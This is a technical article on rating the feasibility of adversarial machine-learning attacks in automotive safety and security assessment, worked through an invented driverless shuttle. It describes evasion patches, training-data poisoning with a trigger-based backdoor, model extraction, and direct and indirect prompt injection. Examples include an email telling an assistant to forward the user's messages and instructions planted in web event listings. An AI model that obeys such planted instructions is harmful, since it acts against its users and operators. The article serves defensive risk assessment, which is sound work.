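# Rating the feasibility of adversarial machine learning attacks in safety and security risk assessment

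## Attack feasibility and adversarial machine learning

Attack feasibility is a rating of how easily someone could carry out a particular attack on a system. Engineers use it with a rating of the harm the attack would do to decide which attacks need a defence. In the car industry standard ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), attack feasibility is a property of an attack path, which is the set of deliberate actions by which an attacker reaches a harmful result.

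Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines these attacks as ones that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of such systems. For example, an attacker may alter a picture so that a classifier mislabels it, or tamper with the examples the classifier learns from. Vehicles now use neural networks to detect pedestrians, so the people who rate attacks on vehicles have to rate these attacks too, using schemes developed for smart cards, software flaws and vehicle networks.

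### Why assessors rate ease and not probability

Safety engineers work with frequencies, such as how often a valve sticks or ice covers a road. Past frequencies are a fair guide to future ones for these hazards, but a less reliable guide for attacks, because attackers react to what has happened before.

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) explain what goes wrong when analysts treat attacks like failures. Their argument is about terrorism, but it applies to any adversary who chooses and learns. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, based on technical difficulty. An attacker who understands the ranking skips the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The attacker carries out the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely have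 a probability of zero. Another attacker, with no idea what will work, might copy the defender's top entry, and then the top prediction would come true even if the ranking were random.

A conventional analysis can misdirect the defender's budget even if it is kept secret. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who never sees the defender's estimates and can strike only one of two targets, say two ports. An attack has a 30 per cent chance of success at the harder port and a 60 per cent chance at the easier one, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, which cuts the loss there to 100,000, or both ports partly, which cuts it to 200,000 at either. A conventional analysis predicts an attack on the easier port, so the defender spends the whole budget there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether that attack will work, and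 turns to the harder port if it won't. Guarding only the easier port then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Attackers in machine learning can often test an attack before carrying it out. For example, someone who wants to fool a camera-based system can download a similar model and try a hundred patterns at home before printing one.

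The historical record is also a poor guide here because there is so little of it. In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and its Joint Research Centre, Dede, Hamon and colleagues described a threat landscape of theoretical analysis and experiments in controlled environments. An attack frequency estimated from that record would be near zero and would justify doing nothing. Dede and colleagues expected wider use of automated vehicles to change the threat landscape quickly.

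So security assessors rate effort. itemis' *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from a maker of risk-assessment tools, describes the rating as a measure of the effort an attack requires, on the ground that attackers pick the path of least effort. This is a simplification, since the first attacker in Brown and Cox's paper does not choose that way. The convention is still sensible for a defender, because an easy path is open to any attacker who wants to use it. But an assessor should not read "high feasibility" as "likely". The experts in the five-attack example made that mistake when they turned technical difficulty into a probability. The convention's drawback is that the rating leaves out motive, so a trivially easy attack that nobody has any reason to make is still rated high.

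### HARA and TARA, step by step

An invented driverless shuttle serves as an example for the procedures. It carries up to ten passengers at no more than 20 km/h on a fixed route between a railway station and a hospital. It detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network, and a language model answers passengers' questions. All ratings of the shuttle, here and later, are illustrative.

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is the safety procedure of ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, describe it for camera perception. The assessor defines the item, here the shuttle's pedestrian detection, and identifies what it does and the situations in which it could fail, such as low sun, rain or a crowd at a stop. The assessor then derives the hazards,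 for instance that the shuttle does not brake for someone crossing, and rates each one on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure is how often the vehicle is in the situation, and controllability is whether anyone could still avert the harm. Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to the most demanding, D, and the assessor then writes a safety goal. For the shuttle, severity is S3 because it weighs several tonnes and many people near a hospital are frail. Exposure is E4, the top class, because people cross its route on every trip. Controllability is C3, the worst class, because nobody on board can brake, and the three ratings together give ASIL D.

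Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is the security procedure of ISO/SAE 21434. It starts from the same definition of the item. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, break it into six activities, which for the shuttle's camera would go like this:

1. Asset identification. The assessor lists what has value and which property of it an attacker could spoil: confidentiality, integrity or availability. Here the asset is the detector's output and the property is integrity. The damage scenario, the harm that follows from losing it, is a collision with a pedestrian.
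2. Threat scenario identification. The assessor names a cause that could bring the damage about, such as someone altering the scene so that the detector misses a person.
3. Impact rating. The damage scenario gets a value of negligible, moderate, major or severe in each of four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. The safety value has to come from ISO 26262, so a collision at S3 counts as severe.
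4. Attack path analysis. The assessor works out the steps an attacker would take, either downwards from the goal with an attack tree or upwards from known weaknesses.
5. Attack feasibility rating. Each path gets one of four values. High means that the path takes little effort, and very low that it takes a great deal.
6. Risk value determination. Impact and feasibility combine into a number from 1 to 5. Where several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the most feasible one counts.

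After that come decisions on treatment: reduce the risk, accept it, and so on.

Assessors thus rate harm on nearly the same scale in both procedures. HARA combines harm with exposure and controllability, while TARA combines it with feasibility, so what the assessor knows about the attacker's work can affect the result only through the feasibility rating in step 5. Assessors commonly base that rating on five factors (elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment), though the standard also allows other methods. Abouelnaga and Jakobs point out that the standard specifies what to do but not how to do it, or exactly what the different values mean.

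The ratings that Pavlitska and colleagues gave show how much room that leaves. They gave a medium rating to a sticker on a vehicle that makes a network see an empty road, because the attacker needs physical proximity. They rated uploading manipulated images into the training data as high, for "easy injection". Both ratings may be right for some vehicle, but injection is easy only if the developer accepts outside images without much checking, and readers can't tell from a two-word reason whether this developer does. They also entered crafted inputs as a hazard in HARA, with controllability C3 because there is no driver. That is reasonable for the harm, but it makes exposure hard to rate, because an analyst can estimate how often the shuttle passes a spot where a patch could hang but can't infer from that how often somebody will hang one.

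### The attacks and the attacker's access

An evasion attack uses an input crafted to make a trained model give a wrong output. For example, researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Many evasion attacks on images rely on changes too small for a person to notice. An attack in the street usually needs more noticeable changes, because it must still work when the distance, angle and light vary.

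In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself during training, so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, if an attacker adds pictures of people with yellow umbrellas, labelled as empty road, the trained detector may miss anyone carrying one. This kind of poisoning, in which a trigger causes the misbehaviour, is called a backdoor. It is hard to find because the model works normally without the trigger.

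In model extraction, the attacker learns details of a model's design or parameters, typically by sending it chosen queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered the hidden dimensions and one layer of commercial language models in this way. Extraction alone does not injure anyone, and it matters for a vehicle mostly because it makes other attacks easier.

Prompt injection is text placed where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. It works because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in an outside source that the model reads. For example, an email might contain an instruction to forward the user's messages to a stranger, and an assistant that reads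 the inbox might follow it.

The effort an attack takes depends on how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals. For example, someone with a copy of an image detector can calculate which pixel changes will most increase its error. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. A customer of an online image-recognition service could do this by adjusting a photograph until its label changes. Many attacks fall in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is worst-case testing.

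Transferability, the tendency of an attack made on one model to work on another, blurs the line between white-box and black-box attacks. An attacker can train a substitute detector, craft a patch against it with full white-box access, and then try that patch on a vehicle whose model they have never seen.

### A flaw in what the model learned

A typical software vulnerability is in particular lines of code. Once the maker rewrites those lines, the attack stops working on every vehicle that takes the update. When an adversarial patch makes a detector miss a pedestrian, there may be no faulty line to rewrite. The network learned a boundary between "person" and "background" from its training images, and the attacker has found a place where that boundary is wrong. ISO/SAE define a weakness as a defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour, which is broad enough to cover this.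 However, their examples are all of the older kind: missing requirements, bad design, bad implementation, poor procedures and outdated functions.

Other models often have the same flaw. Vassilev and colleagues report that a single perturbation can fool a network on most images and that such perturbations also work on other architectures, which suggests that models trained for the same task form similar decision boundaries. This complicates the feasibility rating, because keeping the shuttle's model secret may add less to an attacker's effort than the same secrecy would with ordinary software.

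Repair is uncertain too. The developer can retrain the network on correctly labelled adversarial examples, which helps but is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Many other defences have failed. Vassilev and colleagues report that one pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and that another team defeated thirteen published defences. Defences for language models also face a theoretical limit, because if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it.

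A feasibility rating is, if anything, more useful when nobody can remove a flaw, because it shows how much work it takes to exploit the flaw. Vassilev and colleagues defend adversarial testing in these terms, since closing off known routes can raise the required effort beyond what attackers can or will make. The developer can also change what surrounds the model. Dede and colleagues list countermeasures that include additional sensors and comparing detected signs with a digital map, and either can add steps to an attack path even if the network stays the same.

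### The shuttle's three attack paths

Path A is an evasion attack. Someone puts up a printed patch beside the road, near a crossing, and the camera misses a pedestrian. Dede and colleagues describe a similar attack that uses altered signs and road markings. Their attacker studies the type of camera and classifier, tries out patterns, tests them physically and then alters the sign. The attack affects only vehicles that pass the spot. To people walking by, the alteration may be anything from obvious to invisible.

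In Path B, the detector is compromised before the shuttle drives. Either an outsider gets poisoned images into the training set, or somebody tampers with the pre-trained model on which the shuttle's developer builds. Either is enough, so the path takes the rating of the easier one. Poisoning does not require a break-in. In one of Dede and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, the attacker puts up signs shaped like stop signs that read "SHOP". Cars stop and report an anomaly, a human operator corrects it by teaching the model not to stop for such signs, and the next update applies the correction to the whole fleet. After that, a sticker that turns the T of a real stop sign into an H is enough to cause accidents.

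Path C goes through the passenger assistant, the language model that answers questions about stops and connections and can pass stop requests to the vehicle. The assistant also reads local event listings from the web, so an attacker could either type to it on board or plant text in a listing. The misdirected assistant might send a visitor to the wrong stop or request a halt where nobody wants one. The severity depends largely on what the vehicle does with the assistant's requests. Vassilev and colleagues note that existing defences against prompt injection do not give full protection, and that designers may do better to assume it will sometimes succeed and restrict what the model can access.

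## Choosing a rating scheme

Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 contains three example methods for rating feasibility. In one, the assessor adds up points for the five factors. In another, the assessor multiplies four metrics from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws from 0 to 10. The simplest uses only the attack vector, meaning how close the attacker has to get to the target. For the shuttle, the roadside patch in Path A can be rated medium or very low depending on the method, and the poisoned training data in Path B can be rated low or high.

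### Adding up points for effort

The points method comes from Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators use it to decide whether a product can withstand attackers of a given strength. The scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), also published as ISO/IEC 18045, has a table that assigns points to the effort an attack requires. The sum of these points is the attack potential, and a higher sum means lower feasibility. Annex G has nearly the same table. The values below are as reproduced in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), a paper on rating attacks on vehicle electronics.

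| Factor | Levels and points in Annex G | Differences in Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day (0), 1 week (1), 1 month (4), 6 months (17), longer (19) | extra steps: 2 weeks (2), 2 months (7), 3 months (10), 4 months (13), 5 months (15) |
| Expertise | layman (0), proficient (3), expert (6), multiple experts (8) | none |
| Knowledge of the target | public (0), restricted (3), confidential (7), strictly confidential (11) | same points, but the top two levels are "sensitive" and "critical" |
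| Window of opportunity | unlimited (0), easy (1), moderate (4), difficult (10) | extra level "none": the attack is not possible |
| Equipment | standard (0), specialised (4), bespoke (7), multiple bespoke (9) | none |

Elapsed time runs from the first search for a weakness to the finished attack. Expertise is the attacker's general skill, while knowledge of the target is information about the specific product. That information is restricted if the developer shares it with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, confidential if it stays within named teams, and strictly confidential if only a few individuals have it. Equipment is standard if the attacker can readily get it, specialised if getting it takes some effort or money, and bespoke if it has to be custom-built or its sale is controlled.

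The window of opportunity, the least intuitive factor, combines how long the attacker needs access to the target with how many samples of it the attack uses up. Access is rated easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples, moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and difficult beyond that. It is rated unlimited if the attacker does not risk detection and has no trouble getting samples.

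The assessor then looks up the sum:

| Sum | Feasibility in Annex G | Attack potential in Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | high | Basic |
| 10–13 | high | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | medium | Moderate |
| 20–24 | low | High |
| 25 and over | very low | Beyond High |

Attack potential and feasibility ratings run in opposite directions, so an attack that needs "High" attack potential has low feasibility. Anyone who copies a rating from a certification report into a vehicle assessment has to invert it.

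The bands also served a different purpose originally. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, maps sums of 14 and over to "High", the top assurance level under EU cybersecurity law. A certified product whose easiest attack scores 18 points would therefore qualify for the top level. In a vehicle assessment, the same score means medium feasibility, which combined with a severe impact gives a risk value of 4 out of 5.

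Common Criteria illustrates the sum with a terminal protected by a numeric code. The rules for choosing a code leave 5,026 possibilities if users pick the minimum of four digits, and a lockout limits the attacker to 60 guesses an hour. Finding the right code takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment and no inside information can do this, so only time and access could add points. The published total is 1, but by the table it should be 2, with one point for taking up to a week and one for easy access. The missing point doesn't change the rating here, but it would for an attack path whose total is at the edge of a band.

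### Points for the shuttle

For Path A, suppose that the attacker spends up to a month developing the patch (4), is an expert in attacks on image models (6) and has confidential details of the detector (7). Putting the patch up takes less than a day (1), and an ordinary printer is enough (0). These values sum to 18, which gives a medium feasibility rating. The largest value is for knowledge of the detector. If public information were enough, the sum would be 11 and the rating would be high.

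A first estimate for Path B is (4, 6, 7, 4, 0), which sums to 21, or low feasibility. This attacker also needs a month and expert skill, has to know how the developer collects and labels images, and needs access to the source of those images for some weeks. Path C, in which the attacker plants instructions for the passenger assistant in an event listing, might get (1, 3, 0, 1, 0), which sums to 5, or high feasibility, because someone with moderate skill can try out wordings for a few days on any computer.

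These ratings are for whole paths, but many assessors rate each step separately and then need a rule for combining the ratings. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou et al., 2023) adds the points of all the steps that an attacker has to complete. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025), which describes a tool that rates attacks with language models, takes the highest value of each factor instead. The two rules can give different results for the same attack. Suppose an assessor splits the making of the patch into two steps, training a substitute detector and optimising the patch against it, and both need an expert. Adding raises Path A from 18 to 24, a low feasibility rating, because it counts the expert twice even though the same person can do both steps. Taking the maximum is better for expertise, knowledge and equipment, but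 it is wrong for time, because two consecutive steps of a week each take two weeks. The assessor can avoid the problem by listing the steps but giving points only once, for the complete path.

### Checking the values

Some published copies of the Annex G table differ. Unger and colleagues give the same points as Breier and Hou, except that they merge "none" and "difficult" under window of opportunity into one level worth 10 points. This changes the meaning, because "none" in Common Criteria excludes the attack from consideration.

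Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting's *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* contains a larger discrepancy. Its elapsed-time scale gives 0 points for a week, 1 for a month, 4 for six months, 10 for three years and 19 for ten years. Two independent copies of the table give 17 points for six months, as does the Common Criteria table from which Annex G derives, so 17 is almost certainly right. The paper's version may come from a draft, since it is labelled I.7 and not as part of Annex G.

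If the attacker in Path A needs two months instead of one, the three scales give different ratings. The other four factors add up to 14. On the scale in Röttgermann and colleagues' paper, two months adds 4 points, so the total is 18 and the rating stays medium. Common Criteria has finer steps, and two months adds 7 points, for a total of 21 and a rating of low. In Annex G, anything between one month and six adds 17 points, so the total is 31 and the rating is very low. Before using the table in a spreadsheet or tool, an assessor should check it against the standard, starting with the elapsed-time row.

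Even the correct Annex G scale is awkward for machine learning. It jumps by 13 points at one month, more than the combined width of the medium and low bands, and a physical patch could plausibly take a month or two to develop. Common Criteria describe their values as "not mathematically proven", say evaluators should adapt them to the technology, and allow intermediate values for cases near a boundary. Since Annex G is only an example, an organisation can adopt the monthly steps and say so. It should do this before rating anything, so that an assessor can't choose the scale to get a particular result.

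### CVSS and the attack vector

The second method in Annex G uses the part of CVSS that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit. Breier and Hou give the formula as

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

where V stands for the attack vector, C for attack complexity, P for the privileges the attacker needs, and U for user interaction, meaning whether somebody else has to do something for the attack to work. Each has a fixed weight in CVSS version 3.1. V is 0.85 for an attack over a network, 0.62 for adjacent, 0.55 for local and 0.20 for physical. C is 0.77 if complexity is low and 0.44 if it is high. P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no privileges, and less otherwise. U is 0.85 without user interaction and 0.62 with it. Annex G rates E up to 1.05 as very low, up to 1.99 as low, up to 2.95 as medium, and anything higher as high.

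The third method keeps only V, the attack vector. It rates the feasibility of a network attack as high, an adjacent one as medium, a local one as low and a physical one as very low.

The rating for Path A depends on which attack vector the assessor chooses. With low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, E is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91 if the assessor classes the patch as a physical attack, and the rating is very low. If the assessor classes it as adjacent, E is 2.84 and the rating is medium. The vector-only method gives the same two ratings.

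The CVSS labels "physical" and "adjacent" were not designed for an object beside a road. "Physical" means that the attacker has to touch or handle the vulnerable component, and "adjacent" means that the attacker has to be on the same local network or within range of a short-range radio link such as Bluetooth. "Adjacent" fits a printed patch better, even though no network is involved, because the camera picks up the patch from a distance, much as a radio receiver picks up a signal. Many assessors will choose "physical" because the patch is a physical object and the attacker has to go to the crossing to put it up. But the low weight for physical attacks reflects the difficulty of getting access to a device, and the attacker in Path A touches a lamp post and never the shuttle. Pavlitska and colleagues gave a sticker a medium rating because the attacker needs physical proximity, which amounts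 to treating the attack as "adjacent". Breier and Hou, whose paper is about opening and probing devices, say that attacks on sensors need their own interpretation of feasibility, and no standard has settled what it should be.

Attack complexity is a second judgement call. CVSS rates it high when success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control, which could describe a patch that has to work in whatever light and at whatever angle the shuttle meets it. High complexity lowers the score for an adjacent attack vector from 2.84 to 1.62, which gives a rating of low. Depending on these two judgements, the same formula can give the same patch three of the four ratings.

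In Path B, the attacker can put poisoned images on a website from which the developer collects training data. For a network attack with low complexity, no privileges and no user interaction, E is 3.89, the maximum, and the rating is high. If the assessor treats the work of designing the images as high complexity, E is 2.22, or medium. Path C is also a network attack, but a passenger has to ask about events before the assistant reads the planted listing. This counts as user interaction and lowers E to 2.84, or medium.

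With low complexity throughout, the results are:

| Path | Points | CVSS formula | Attack vector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, called physical | 18, medium | 0.91, very low | very low |
| A, called adjacent | 18, medium | 2.84, medium | medium |
| B, poisoned training images | 21, low | 3.89, high | high |
| C, planted text for the assistant | 5, high | 2.84, medium | high |

The methods produce different orders as well as different levels. By points, Path B is the hardest of the three because it takes an expert a month and requires information that the developer does not share. By the CVSS formula, it is the easiest, ahead of a prompt injection that someone with moderate skill could work out in a few days. The formula has no separate terms for time, skill or inside knowledge, so an assessor can reflect them only in the choice between low and high complexity. A developer who ranked defences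 by the last two columns would start with the training data and might never get to the patch.

### The cap on physical attacks

The 0.91 for a physical Path A is the highest score any physical attack can get, because the other three weights are already at their maximum. It is still below 1.05, where "low" begins. Breier and Hou conclude from this that two of the three methods in Annex G rate every attack that requires physical access as very low, however weak the target's protection. In their example, a cryptographic key shared by a whole fleet behind an open debugging port gets the same rating as a key inside a tested secure chip. Under the points method, reading out memory through an open port takes between 3 and 13 points depending on the attacker's situation, so its feasibility is always rated high.

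They also looked at ten successful published attacks on automotive components, including keyless entry systems, immobilisers and gateway computers. Both methods would have rated all ten very low, because researchers needed physical access for the hardware step. Since they chose the attacks themselves and included only successes, the sample can't show how often a very low rating is correct, but it does show that the rating does not measure whether an attack works.

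The cap affects which risks get fixed, because a very low feasibility gives a risk value of at most 2 in the standard's example risk matrix, even when the impact is severe. In Breier and Hou's experience, many organisations reduce only risks with a value of 3 or more. Their worked example is a vehicle gateway with seven physical attack paths, and such an organisation would have derived no security requirements from these paths. Similarly, if an assessor classed Path A as physical, a possible collision with a pedestrian would get a risk value of 2, and the shuttle operator would not have to address it.

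The cap has some justification for theft of data or loss of service across a fleet, where ranking attacks by distance is a decent approximation. Someone who attacks over a network can reach a thousand vehicles from another country, while someone who needs physical access reaches one and may get caught. The ranking is a poor approximation for Path A, because the patch works on every shuttle that passes the crossing, the attacker can be gone before a shuttle arrives, and one collision is enough to make the impact severe.

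The points method has no such cap, but it leaves much more to the assessor's judgement. Breier and Hou rated one hardware attack, an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a check during start-up or an update. Its score ranged from 27 points down to 11, covering all four ratings, depending on whether somebody had already published the attack and who was carrying it out. The method also doesn't guarantee that anyone examines the target. Breier and Hou describe an automotive tool that always assumes that extracting keys from a security chip requires bespoke equipment and has a difficult window of opportunity. Those two values alone add up to 17 points, and the tool rates the attack's feasibility as very low for every chip.

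### Disputes over the window of opportunity

The window of opportunity is the most criticised of the five factors. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (2022), Greiner, Massierer and colleagues describe their first months applying the standard at an automotive supplier. According to Breier and Hou's summary of the paper, the points method gave inconsistent results that often did not match reality, analysts understood the window of opportunity in very different ways, and modifying the scales would address these problems. Breier and Hou also cite *WOLVES* (2025), in which Kamtam and colleagues object that the factor does not separate remote attacks from physical ones, and estimate it by simulation instead of expert judgement.

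Path A shows how the first problem arises. The other four factors come to 17 points. One analyst thinks of access to the street, which anybody has, and writes "unlimited", which keeps the total at 17 and the rating at medium. Another thinks of the time it takes to put up the patch and writes "easy", for a total of 18, also medium. A third reasons that the patch has to stay up for a week or two until a pedestrian crosses at the wrong moment, and writes "moderate", for a total of 21, which is low. A fourth expects the road crew to take it down long before that and writes "difficult", for a total of 27, which is very low. All four have the same facts and the same definition, but they disagree about what the attacker needs access to and for how long. The definition was written for someone with a smart card on a workbench and doesn't settle either question.

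Kamtam and colleagues' objection is also easy to reproduce. A car's owner has unlimited access to it, and so does anyone who can reach it over the internet at any hour. Both get 0 points, even though the remote attacker doesn't need to own the car or be near it.

Breier and Hou offer a partial remedy, which is to use the window of the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the damage. For Path A that is any passer-by, who needs a few minutes at the spot and runs a small risk of being seen, so "easy" is right and the score of 1 stands. Whether the patch survives until a pedestrian comes along affects how often the attack succeeds, which an assessor should deal with separately. The rule would bring the four analysts' ratings closer together, but it doesn't fix the scale.

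One argument for a simpler scheme is that the precision of the points method is an illusion. Röttgermann and colleagues come close to this position. They argue that counting points can't remove the uncertainty in the inputs, which are expert judgements on which experts differ. They tested a shorter scheme called HEAVENS, which many carmakers and suppliers already use. It leaves out elapsed time and grades each of the other four factors from 0 to 3. Across all 256 combinations, it gave the same feasibility rating as the points method in 189 cases, a higher one in 55 and a lower one in 12, and the two ratings never differed by more than one level.

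That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the comparison set elapsed time in the points method to half the sum of the other four factors. It therefore shows only that time adds little when the other factors determine it, and for a learned component they often don't. An expert may need a month to develop a patch from scratch, but only an afternoon if the detector resembles one that others have already attacked. In Path A the other four factors sum to 14, so the formula would give elapsed time 7 points, for a total of 21 and a low rating. If the attacker actually needs a month, elapsed time gets 4 points, for a total of 18 and a medium rating. HEAVENS also gives a medium rating, with 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5, but it would give the same rating if the attack took a year.

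The argument about expert disagreement is harder to dismiss. No one has measured how far independent teams agree when they rate the same attacks under each of the three methods. Breier and Hou name this as future work for their own rules. Two raters will probably agree on the attack vector for attacks on networks and devices, and this consistency is the usual defence of using it. The defence fails for an object placed in front of a camera, because the raters first have to agree whether the attack is "physical" or "adjacent", and those labels are two full levels apart.

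### What suits a learned component

The attack vector is useful early on, before anyone has chosen a model or a supplier of training data. An assessor can sort dozens of attack paths in an hour and see that the shuttle has two that start on the internet. But the attacker's distance has little to do with how hard it is to attack a model. Printed patches, poisoned images and planted text all exploit something in the model, and most of the work is finding out what. A team that uses the vector should write down beforehand how to label objects, sounds and lights aimed at a sensor, and it should not discard a path just because it was rated very low. For hardware, Breier and Hou want organisations that normally use the vector or CVSS to switch to a points-based rating where an attack could matter.

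The advantage of CVSS is that it is well known in software security. Röttgermann and colleagues consider its common use in vulnerability databases its main benefit, and a shuttle operator who receives a report about a flaw in the assistant's software will probably find a CVSS score attached. Two of its metrics also apply to attacks on models. Complexity can represent an attack's dependence on light and angle, and user interaction can represent the need for a passenger to ask the right question. But the formula has no metric that separates white-box from black-box attacks. Attacks by someone with a copy of the detector and by someone who has only seen the shuttle drive past get the same score unless the assessor changes the complexity from low to high.

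The points method is the only one of the three with separate entries for the time, skill, knowledge of the model, and computing equipment that an attack on a model requires, so it can reflect a change in any of them. For example, if the shuttle's developer published the detector, the knowledge value in Path A would fall from 7 to 0 and the rating would rise from medium to high. The other two methods would give the same result as before.

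The scheme's weak point for learned components is that the total hides the individual scores. Breier and Hou mention that Schröder and Breier, in earlier work on machine-learning models in automated driving, measured damage and effort with separate indicators and concluded that a single value cannot express the attacker's effort. The factors also leave out the probability that an attack succeeds. A patch that fools the detector on one pass in twenty gets the same points as one that works every time, although the Common Criteria let an evaluator depart from the calculated rating when an attack relies on an unlikely event.

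Even so, points are the best of the three schemes for rating attacks on a model, if the assessor records all five values and the reason for each. A later reader who saw only the total of 18 would not know that seven of those points depend on the detector's design staying confidential.

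## Rating time, expertise and equipment when attack code is public

The 18 points for the roadside patch in Path A are based on an expert working on it for up to a month. Time and expertise make up 10 of those points, and both depend on how much of the work others have already published. Free toolkits contain the standard algorithms for fooling an image model, and AI systems can write some of the remaining code. So before choosing values, the assessor has to decide whether to rate the person who first works out the attack or someone who repeats it.

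### The two phases in smart-card evaluation

Smart-card evaluators distinguish between these two people, although the general Common Criteria method does not. Their guidance, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), divides every attack into two phases. Identification includes creating the attack, building any test equipment, and demonstrating that the attack succeeds on the product. It produces a script, which is a step-by-step description of how to carry out the attack. Exploitation is repeating the attack on another copy of the product using the script, and evaluators assume that a different person does this.

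The split exists because organisations that rely on certified cards need to know how hard an attack is to find and how hard it is for others to repeat once the script is on the internet. For example, an attacker who wants to disturb a chip during a security check may spend weeks finding the right spot and the right moment. The script gives both, so the next attacker can skip the search and may need less skill. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, exploitation gets no points.

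Evaluators rate identification and exploitation on separate scales and add the results, because the two phases together make up the complete attack. The same amount of time gets more points in exploitation. Work of up to a day gets 1 point in identification and 3 in exploitation, and work of up to a month gets 3 and 6. This seems reasonable because every later attacker has to spend the exploitation time again.

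On these scales, identification in Path A would get 13 points: 3 for the month, 5 for the expert, 4 for confidential details of the detector, 0 for access to samples (which replaces the window of opportunity) and 1 for standard equipment. Someone who receives the finished patch as a file needs a few hours and a printer, which adds 3 points for time and 2 for equipment under exploitation. The sum of 18 matches the Annex G total only by coincidence, and the Annex G bands don't apply to it.

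Evaluators assume from the start that the script will become public, so the sum stays the same when it does. The Joint Interpretation Library calls this assumption a worst case, because criminals who attack for profit may not share a script with their rivals. The sum can still fall later. If a new type of attack also works on other products, evaluators count the work of developing it only until the certification bodies agree that the technique is mature. After that, evaluators count only the work of applying it.

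### Whose effort counts for a vehicle

Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 makes no such split. Assessors judge elapsed time against what experts know at the time of the rating. They can use the same table to rate either the first attacker, who develops the attack, or a follower, who repeats it once it is known. Breier and Hou rated both for four attacks on vehicle electronics that lack specific countermeasures. The values below assume an unlimited window of opportunity.

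| Hardware attack | First attacker | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic fault during a start-up or update check | (17, 6, 0, 0, 4) = 27, very low | (1, 6, 0, 0, 4) = 11, high |
| Voltage glitch on an access check | (4, 6, 0, 0, 4) = 14, medium | (1, 3, 0, 0, 4) = 8, high |
| Power analysis of an unprotected cipher | (4, 6, 0, 0, 4) = 14, medium | (1, 3, 0, 0, 4) = 8, high |
| Reading memory through an open port | (1, 3, 0, 0, 0) = 4, high | (0, 3, 0, 0, 0) = 3, high |

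The electromagnetic attack's 16-point drop comes entirely from elapsed time, since the first attacker needs more than a month and the follower at most a week. The drop looks so large because the Annex G scale jumps 13 points at one month. Breier and Hou derived the values from published attacks and did not time any followers, so the table shows how sensitive the rating is, not how fast followers work.

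They recommend rating the follower unless there is evidence that the attacker must repeat the search on every unit. Procedures and extracted secrets have plenty of time to spread, because vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade. This exception will seldom help a developer of neural networks, because every vehicle in a fleet usually runs the same trained model.

For an attack on a model, however, "follower" could mean someone who has a finished patch for this shuttle and only needs to print it, or someone who has a general tool for making patches and still needs to make one that works on this shuttle's detector. A finished patch is like the smart-card script, while a general tool is more like a mature technique, where applying it to a new product still adds points but inventing it no longer does. Unless somebody has published a patch for the shuttle's detector or a closely related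 one, the assessor should rate the person with the tool.

### What public toolkits supply

In 2020 CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, published a note on the vulnerability of neural networks to crafted inputs. The note listed three libraries with reference versions of popular attacks: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Foolbox and CleverHans.

ART has the widest scope. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, it covers evasion, poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks, which deduce facts about the training data. It works on images, audio, video and tables, and can attack object detectors as well as classifiers. The Linux Foundation, whose AI branch took over the project from IBM in 2020, counts 39 attack modules. The release notes in NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* list support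 for version 8 and later of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors. If the shuttle's camera uses one of these versions, an attacker no longer has to write the code that connects the attack to the detector.

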